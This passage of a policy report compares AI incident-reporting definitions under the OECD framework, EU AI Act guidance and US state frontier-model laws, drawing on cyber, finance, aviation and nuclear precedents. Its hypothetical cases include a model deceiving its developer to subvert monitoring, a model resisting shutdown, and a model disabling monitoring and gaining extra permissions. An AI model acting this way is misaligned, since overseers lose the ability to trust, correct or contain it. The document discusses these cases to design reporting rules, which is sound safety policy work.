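### What a legislature could copy

A state could copy some of the OECD's phrases without changing its own thresholds. "Directly or indirectly" would make it clearer whether a model causes an injury when a human acts on its advice. "Series of events" would let a state add up losses that are individually too small to report. Perset and Aranda included that phrase partly so that smaller incidents could together count as a serious one.

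The broadest term, AI incident, would not work as a reporting trigger. If New York required a report on every AI incident within 72 hours, a developer would have to report copyright infringements in its training data and misinformation from its chatbot. Agencies would receive far more reports than they could read, and few would concern public safety.

A legislature also could not replace the states' catastrophic thresholds with the term "AI disaster", because the OECD measures a disaster against a community's ability to cope, while the states count casualties and dollars. If a model destroyed a $2 billion data centre owned by a rich company, the damage would exceed the state threshold but might not strain the surrounding city. An accident that killed 20 people in a remote town could overwhelm the town's only hospital and still fall below the threshold.

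The hazard category is the most attractive for early warning but the hardest to enforce. Any model that is good at hacking could plausibly lead to serious harm from the day its developer finishes training it. Perset and Aranda count such risks as hazards, and because a hazard can be a "circumstance" that continues for years, it is unclear when a 72-hour deadline would start. A company could face a penalty for failing to report a risk that was already widely known.

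A statute could solve this by listing the kinds of hazard that count. New York's June 2025 text came close, listing events such as the theft of model weights and failed controls. Legislators who want hazards reported would probably do better to start with that list than with the OECD's general definition.

### The Commission's attempt at alignment

The European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems is the most direct official attempt to follow the OECD. The Commission announced the draft on 26 September 2025 in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* and invited comments until 7 November. It writes in the guidance that incident monitoring under the Act seeks to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible", and it quotes the OECD's definitions of an incident and a serious incident.

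Guidance can interpret the Act but can't add to it, so the Commission could not use it to make hazards or harm to communities reportable. Most of the guidance's detailed tests come from other EU rules. Its examples of serious harm to health follow guidance on medical devices, and its factors for environmental damage come from a directive on environmental crime.

The draft also covers less misuse than the OECD does, although the Act's wording may have left room for the OECD's broader approach. The draft requires intended use or foreseeable misuse, and it excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors. Perset and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system, built for security, that someone uses to surveil people without their consent. The OECD treats this as misuse that can cause an incident. Under the draft, the provider would first have to consider whether it could reasonably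 have foreseen that use.

The template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, follows the OECD framework even less closely. It clearly matches only two of the framework's seven mandatory criteria, the description and the submitter. It partly covers two more, since providers discuss likely causes in free text and choose from the harms in Article 3(49) instead of the OECD's list. It has no field for a title or supporting material, and no severity scale.

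To add these reports to an OECD database, an official would have to read each one to assign a severity and to separate physical harm from psychological harm, which share one box in the template. Some other fields, such as those for serial number, lot number and firmware version, suit physical products. They would help with a batch of faulty medical devices but not with a recruitment tool on a website. The template also has a useful field for developers with several reports to file, where they list which other authorities have already received a report and under which law.

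The Commission does not appear to have published the final guidance by early December 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins had expected it to apply from 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus then postponed the reporting duty to December 2027 at the earliest, which made the guidance less urgent. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, wrote after the omnibus, still describes the guidance as a draft. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered the Commission's latest draft template, for fundamental rights assessments, but did not mention final guidance on incidents.

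The delay gives the Commission time to add a severity scale and the OECD's types of harm, neither of which would require amending the Act. These additions would help the Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the omnibus makes the Office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and that the Office will receive serious incident reports under this new power. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool that ran on its own model, one failure could lead to two reports to the Office on different templates. If the templates shared a few fields, officials could match the reports.

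### The precedent of "AI system"

Legislators have already widely copied the OECD's definition of an AI system, which first appeared in its 2019 AI Principles and was revised in November 2023. In the current version, an AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input what outputs to produce, for explicit or implicit objectives. The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can affect physical or virtual environments. Systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

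| Law | Term defined | Main change from the OECD text |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Artificial intelligence | Follows the 2019 version, which refers to "human-defined objectives" |
| EU AI Act (2024) | AI system | Moves autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence, and makes adaptiveness optional |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | AI system | Almost none |
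| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | AI system | Omits autonomy and adaptiveness |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | AI system | Omits "content" from the examples of outputs |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | AI *model* | Omits adaptiveness and the examples of outputs |

California's legislators used OECD language in the act that defines a critical safety incident, but they applied it to a "model", while the EU applies it to a "system". The shared wording still needs interpretation, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists separate guidelines to help companies decide whether they have an AI system.

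The definition had strong political backing. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, the OECD's principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI and formed the basis for the G20's principles. Incident terms might spread the same way. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that the EU is again seeking global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that Henna Virkkunen has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are often international.

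The OECD definition of an AI system probably spread mainly because legislators can define the technology broadly without regulating all of it heavily. The EU AI Act can use a broad definition because its heaviest duties apply only to listed uses and the most capable models. California's SB 53 can do the same because it regulates only frontier models. But no later provision narrows the effect of a harm threshold. If California lowered its catastrophe threshold from more than 50 casualties to one, developers would have to report many more events, and some would face penalties for failing to report them.

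Thresholds also depend on what a government wants to do with the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, including the policy goal, the type of incident and how far a risk has materialised. An emergency agency mainly needs to hear about events that could injure many people. A product regulator also wants to know about a recruitment tool that rejects women, which needs correcting even though it is not an emergency.

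A common threshold is still possible. California, New York and Illinois word theirs identically, because New York and Illinois had roughly the same goals as California. For the states and the EU to agree, one side would have to change its goals as well as its wording. The OECD's list of harm types seems much more likely to spread to other laws than any particular meaning of "serious".

### Redrafting the state definition

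A state could adopt the OECD's structure and keep its own thresholds. Under such a redraft, a critical safety incident would be an event, circumstance or series of events in which one or more frontier models, or unauthorised access to their weights:

1. directly or indirectly leads to a death or bodily injury, if the event involves a loss of control or a weight breach;
2. directly or indirectly leads to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of the ways that the act already lists; or
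3. could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, if a model has deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception.

A legislature could go further by dropping the separate categories and requiring a report of any serious AI incident or serious AI hazard involving a frontier model. The table compares the two versions with current law.

| Event | Current state law | Redraft with state thresholds | Any serious AI incident or hazard |
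|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends a wrong dose and one person dies | Probably no | Probably no | Yes |
| A model openly resists shutdown for two days and hurts nobody | No | No | Probably, as a hazard |
| A thief copies model weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | Unclear |
| Agents from several companies, with no human oversight, carry out 100 cyberattacks that each destroy $20 million of equipment | Probably no | Yes | Yes |
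| A runaway robot arm breaks a worker's finger | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the state considers serious |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test | If this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe | If a catastrophe could plausibly follow | If a death could plausibly follow |

The first version also covers the 100 cyberattacks, and developers don't have to measure how much a deception has increased catastrophic risk. But "plausibly" is a low standard, so a lawyer might advise the developer of a very capable model to report almost every attempt to deceive the monitoring team.

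The second version covers far more of what safety researchers worry about, including a model that resists shutdown. It could still miss weight theft, one of the clearest warning signs. The OECD's terms cover events that involve the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, and a thief with a stolen password can copy a file without running any AI. The theft is arguably a hazard because the thief might use the model later, but a legislature that wants these reports should list weight theft explicitly. The second version would also replace fairly specific categories with two vague words, "serious" and "plausibly", in a law that carries penalties.

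If one state adopted either version alone, the three states would no longer share a definition. Developers would have to classify each event twice under American law, and a federal rule that matched New York's definition might not match California's.

The states could get much of the benefit without changing their definitions by adding three OECD fields to their reporting forms: severity, type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. An agency could probably add these as optional fields without new legislation. California's yearly summary could then include how many critical safety incidents were hazards and how many had killed someone, and researchers could compare those figures with figures from any other country that used the same fields.

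## What other industries show about common incident definitions

Other industries have been trying to coordinate incident reports for much longer than AI regulators have. Governments that want to do this can share four things:

- a *definition*, which settles which events companies must report;
- a *severity scale*, which ranks events by how bad they are;
- a *form*, which asks for the same facts everywhere;
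- a *place of filing*, from which one report reaches every authority that needs it.

They can share any of these without the others. For instance, the OECD offers the first three for AI, but no country has to use them. Among the industries below, only aviation has a definition of a reportable event that nearly every country accepts. The others found it easier to agree on a form or a scale.

### Duplicate cyber reports in the United States

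Cybersecurity is the closest comparison with AI, because many authorities want reports of the same event and each has written its own rule. In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a reporting rule for companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care. Because another rule would add to the duplication, Congress also created a council of federal agencies to harmonise the existing ones.

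The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which leads the council and includes CISA, published a study of the problem in September 2023. Leaders of 33 departments and agencies contributed (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*). According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), DHS found 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, 45 of them in effect and the rest proposed, and analysed the rules of 22 agencies. Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days. Some communications companies had to send the same agency two reports on one incident. Agencies also interpreted phrases such as "substantial loss" differently, so using the same words did not guarantee the same result.

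DHS proposed a model definition for agencies to adopt. A company would report a cyber incident that leads to, or could reasonably lead to, one of these outcomes:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a network;
- disruption of the company's operations, or a significant adverse effect on them;
- exposure of non-public personal information about a significant number of people;
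- potential disruption of other critical infrastructure.

The company would normally have 72 hours. DHS also recommended a common form, common terms and more sharing of reports between agencies.

The council could only recommend these changes, and CISA departed from the model in its own proposed rule seven months later. *Federal Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, a 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes CISA's version. CISA's definition omits incidents that could lead to a listed outcome but have not, and it replaces the category for personal information with one for breaches that come through a cloud provider or another supplier. CISA had less freedom than the model's drafters because CIRCIA sets its own minimum criteria. Still, CISA is part of DHS, and if DHS could not get it to use the definition, independent regulators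 were unlikely to adopt it quickly.

In July 2026 GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) identified 48 federal regulations, from 27 agencies, that require companies to report cyber incidents. DHS had counted 45, but it used a different method, so the difference may not reflect a real increase. There is no sign that the number has fallen. By May 2026 DHS had not reported on its progress with any of the council's eight recommendations. A forum of regulators that had informally explored harmonisation had been inactive since late 2024. Industry representatives told GAO that the lack of standard definitions was holding agencies back, although DHS had already published a standard definition.

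### The exception for "substantially similar" reports

CIRCIA also has a provision similar to the states' equivalence clauses. Under the statutory text on govinfo, a company need not report to CISA if it must already report "substantially similar information" to another federal agency within a "substantially similar timeframe". The exception takes effect only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a mechanism for sharing reports. The agreement must require the other agency to pass reports on in time to meet CIRCIA's own deadlines, according to FindLaw's copy of the text.

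This design has two advantages over the state clauses. CISA still receives the report, while California and Illinois might receive nothing. The exception also seems to apply to each incident separately. If the other agency doesn't require a report on an incident, the company has no similar report to rely on and must still tell CISA. If a state copied this wording, it could accept a federal AI rule that omitted deception by a model, and developers would still have to report deception to the state.

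The disadvantage is that companies must wait for agencies to reach agreements. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) points out that CISA's proposed rule named no existing requirement that would qualify. At public meetings in June 2026, companies asked CISA to accept more of the reports they already make. CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to revisiting the "substantially similar" standard. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was more encouraging in September, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

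CISA missed the October 2025 deadline that Congress had set for the final rule, then planned to finish in May 2026, and later in September. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The government had not released the text when Wiley described the review in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so companies couldn't tell whether the exception would help them. More than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the exception had not yet spared any company from filing a report.

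When the rule takes effect, AI developers may have another office to notify. The proposed version covers companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, unless they are small and meet none of the criteria for their sector. A large developer whose model weights were stolen would probably have suffered a "substantial loss of confidentiality" and would have 72 hours to tell CISA, even if nobody was hurt. None of the three state AI laws requires that report. But a state could not accept CISA's rule in place of its own, because CISA's rule covers cyber incidents in general and would leave out many cases of a model deceiving its developer.

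Forms have been easier to agree on. American power companies can use the Energy Department's incident form for reports under a separate grid-security standard, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The thresholds differ, so a company still has to decide twice whether an event is reportable. CISA revised its own form in November 2026 to describe attacks using terms from ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that security teams already used. Since 2016, federal agencies have also shared a severity scale for cyber incidents, from 0 to 5, which they use to coordinate their response. Companies' reporting duties don't depend on it.

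### The EU's proposed single entry point

The European Commission has focused on where companies file reports. In November 2025 it proposed a single entry point, a website that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run. A company would submit one report there, and the system would send it to each authority that needs it. The website would cover incidents under several laws, including those on network security, personal data and the resilience of financial firms.

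A hospital that loses patient records in a ransomware attack may currently have to notify both a cybersecurity authority and a data protection authority, through different channels. Under the proposal it would file once, but it would still have to check the attack against two definitions, because "significant incident" in the network security law and "personal data breach" in the data protection law would remain separate. The Commission also proposed bringing the rules somewhat closer by giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach and requiring reports only of breaches likely to create a high risk for people.

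The proposal is in the data and cybersecurity part of the digital omnibus, which legislators have handled separately from the AI amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted it by early December 2026. If they adopt it, ENISA would have about 18 months to prepare the website, so it is unlikely to open before the middle of 2028.

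The proposed list of laws does not include the AI Act. That seems a missed opportunity, because a theft of model weights could be reportable under both the Code of Practice and the network security law. Legislators could add the AI Act without changing its definition of a serious incident. But the entry point would not help with American reports, since an EU law can't require California to accept a filing on ENISA's website.

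### Finance and its common form

Financial firms also face overlapping duties. GAO counted 15 federal regulations across the sector that require cyber incident reports, though not all of them apply to every firm. According to Ampyx Cyber, a few industry participants at a GAO panel said one incident could be reportable under three separate definitions: within 72 hours to the credit union regulator, within 24 to 72 hours to CISA under its proposed rule, and within four business days under the securities regulator's rules.

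The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that the G20 set up to monitor the financial system, has tried to standardise the reports. It published a common vocabulary for cyber incidents in 2018. In April 2025 it published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a standard set of fields for reporting operational incidents, including cyber incidents. The format covers an incident from the first notice to the final report, and the FSB also published a machine-readable version.

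National authorities still decide which incidents a bank must report, how quickly and to whom, and they can adopt all, part or none of the FIRE format. This is probably why the FSB could finish it, since no regulator had to give up a threshold. But even if every authority adopted FIRE, a bank operating in ten countries could still have to apply ten definitions and send ten reports, although it could fill in most of them from one database.

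Since January 2025, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms has given them one set of criteria for a "major" incident and one set of reporting templates. The EU could do this because a single legislature had authority over all the firms and their supervisors, whereas no body has that authority over both the EU and the American states.

### Aviation's shared definition

Countries can agree on a definition, as they have in aviation. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and let its council adopt technical standards as annexes to the treaty. The council adopted Annex 13, on accident investigation, in 1951.

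Under Annex 13, an *accident* is an event during the operation of an aircraft in which someone is killed or seriously injured, the aircraft suffers major structural damage, or it goes missing. The annex defines its terms in detail. For example, serious injuries include those that need more than 48 hours in hospital and most broken bones, but not simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose. The American AI laws give no comparable detail on what counts as a bodily injury.

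Annex 13 also covers near misses. It defines a *serious incident* as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. "High probability" is vague too, but investigators can compare an event with a list of examples.

A country that can't or won't follow a standard exactly must notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38 of the Convention, and ICAO then tells the other members. American rules, for example, list events that an operator must report immediately, such as a fire in flight. The right to differ makes it much easier for countries to accept a common text, because none has to change its law before the text takes effect.

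The definition in Annex 13 is less uniform than it looks. ICAO can't fine a country that departs from the standard, and countries don't always notify ICAO when their rules differ from it. Annex 13 also governs what countries tell one another, while each country's own law governs what airlines must report to its authorities. Countries accepted this limited standard partly because they need one another's help. If a French-built aircraft owned by an Irish company crashes in Brazil, investigators in all three countries may hold part of the evidence.

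### Nuclear power's severity scale

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments wanted a quick way to tell the public how serious a nuclear event was. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it.

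Officials give an event separate ratings for its effects on people and the environment, its effects on radiation barriers inside the plant, and the loss of *defence in depth*, the layers of protection that should prevent an accident. They use the highest of the three. An event that released no radiation can still reach level 3 if it left almost no safeguards in place, so the scale covers near misses as well as disasters.

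INES is voluntary and does not replace any country's reporting rules. Its other main weakness is that the country where the event occurred chooses the rating, often before anyone knows the full facts. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to 5 a week after the tsunami of March 2011 and to 7 only after a month, too late to guide the initial emergency response.

| Industry | What governments share | What still differs | Time taken | What made it possible |
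|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cybersecurity | One form for two electricity regimes; a severity scale inside government | Definitions, deadlines, most forms and places of filing | Model definition within 18 months of CIRCIA, but still not in general use three years later | Agencies could agree on forms without changing their own thresholds |
| EU cybersecurity | A place of filing, if legislators adopt the proposal | Definitions | Proposed in November 2025; could open in 2028 at the earliest | One legislature and an existing EU agency |
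| Finance, worldwide | A vocabulary and a form | Thresholds, deadlines and places of filing | About seven years from vocabulary to form | Voluntary adoption |
| Aviation | A definition, and a format for sending accident data to ICAO | National reporting rules and filed differences | Seven years from treaty to annex | A treaty, a common goal and the right to differ |
| Nuclear power | A severity scale | National reporting rules | Four years after Chernobyl | A disaster, measurable harm and voluntary adoption |

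### The case for letting AI definitions differ

The laws serve different purposes, which is a good reason to keep their definitions different. The EU's AI Act is mainly about product safety and fundamental rights, while the state laws are mainly about catastrophes, and California's reports go to an emergency office. Under a single definition, either that office would receive many reports it can't act on, or European authorities would not receive reports they need.

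Other industries' experience supports this argument. Countries can share the definition in Annex 13 because accident investigators in every country are trying to prevent further crashes. American cyber incident reporting rules still differ partly because the securities regulator wants investors to learn of a breach, while CISA wants to warn other potential victims.

Another argument is that regulators will learn more if they try different definitions while AI reporting is new. Nobody yet knows which events give the most useful warning. CSIS describes the states as test beds for AI policy and thinks their experiments should inform federal law. One of its examples is outside evaluation of models. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill, and Illinois later made it compulsory.

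The American experiment with incident definitions is small, though, because the three states use the same text. New York dropped its original definition before anyone had filed a report under it, so regulators never found out whether reports of harmless thefts and failed controls would have been useful. Comparing state reports with EU reports would be more informative, but pooled state summaries and EU confidentiality rules will make that difficult. Differing definitions are therefore a better argument for a common form than against one.

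A poor definition is less likely to become permanent if a standing body can revise it, as ICAO has done many times with Annex 13.

### What the differences cost

Reporting currently takes a large AI developer a modest amount of work, since it has to apply two main definitions and write a handful of reports. But it has to do this work while responding to the incident. Participants in GAO's industry panels said that reporting to several agencies reduced the time they could spend on that response.

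The cost would also grow if more states wrote their own definitions, as they did for data breaches. California's data-breach law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 all 50 states had one, with different deadlines and definitions of personal information. Congress never replaced them with a national law. CSIS lists frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that resemble the existing state acts, so states have not yet diverged this way on AI.

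People who want to pool data face a bigger problem. The table covers 20 hypothetical events in one year, all involving large developers that have signed the EU's Code. It is based on the assumptions that the Code covers thefts of weights and that chatbot errors caused the deaths.

| Event | Number | Reports to each state | Reports to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts of model weights that hurt nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 |
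| Deaths caused by chatbots that remained under control | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Deceptions of a developer that materially raise catastrophic risk | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Loss of control that injures a worker's hand | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 5 | 16 |

If each authority published only its total, a researcher who added up the figures for the three states and the EU would get 31 incidents. A more careful researcher who guessed that the states had received the same five reports would still know only that the true number was between 16 and 21. Neither researcher could tell whether Europe had 16 incidents and California five because incidents were more common in Europe or because the EU's definition was wider.

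A common definition would solve this. A common form with a shared reference number for each event would mostly solve it too, if the authorities were willing to match their records. But the form would not reveal events that no law covers, such as an unreleased model that openly resists shutdown and harms nobody.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Some of these arrangements depend on features that AI incidents lack. Nuclear officials can measure radiation doses and releases in agreed units, but there is no unit for loss of control of a model. An aircraft crash is hard to overlook, whereas a developer may not notice deception by a model for months. An AI severity scale based only on harm would also give a zero rating to most of the events that worry safety researchers.

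Defence in depth, an idea from nuclear safety, could help with that. Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards to contain a model: limited permissions, monitoring and a network with no outside connection. If the model disabled the monitoring and gained extra permissions but could not leave the network, officials could rate the event by the one safeguard that remained. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as a safeguard, or a developer with ten weak ones would look safer than a developer with two strong ones.

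The purpose of collecting reports also matters. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed nine safety-critical American industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people are less willing to describe their mistakes to an authority that may fine them. Aviation separates the two. Investigations under Annex 13 aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

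The AI laws mostly combine the two goals, since large developers can be fined over the same reports that are meant to provide lessons. A shared definition of a near miss would therefore be easier to introduce in a separate, confidential and voluntary system. Nobody would face a penalty for misunderstanding the definition, so it could be broad, and the organisers could change it as they learned. But companies might leave out their most embarrassing failures, so a voluntary system could not replace the compulsory reports.

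Wei and Heim also stress that different people often know about different incidents, or different parts of the same one. They cite a study estimating that the aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. AI incidents may be more like pesticide incidents, where farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories each hold some of the evidence. A developer can see its model's activity logs, but a hospital or an employer may be the first to see the harm. A common form would help officials connect reports from these different sources, even if only the developer had a legal duty to file one.

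The experience of cybersecurity is a reason not to rely on recommendations. DHS had a workable definition in 2023, but no agency had to adopt it and no deadline applied. If Congress or the states want AI agencies to share a form or accept one another's reports, they would do better to name the agency responsible and set a date, though CIRCIA shows that a date may not be enough.

Aviation's system of filed differences seems the easiest to copy. Governments could agree on a reference definition, perhaps the one the three states already share, and publish a list of where their own laws depart from it. Illinois and New York would have almost nothing to list at first. The EU's list would be long, but it would show developers that discrimination counts in Europe and that deception without harm does not. If California later made failed safeguards reportable, it would add one line. The list would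 not reduce the number of reports, and somebody would have to keep it accurate, but it would not require a treaty or a change to any statute.
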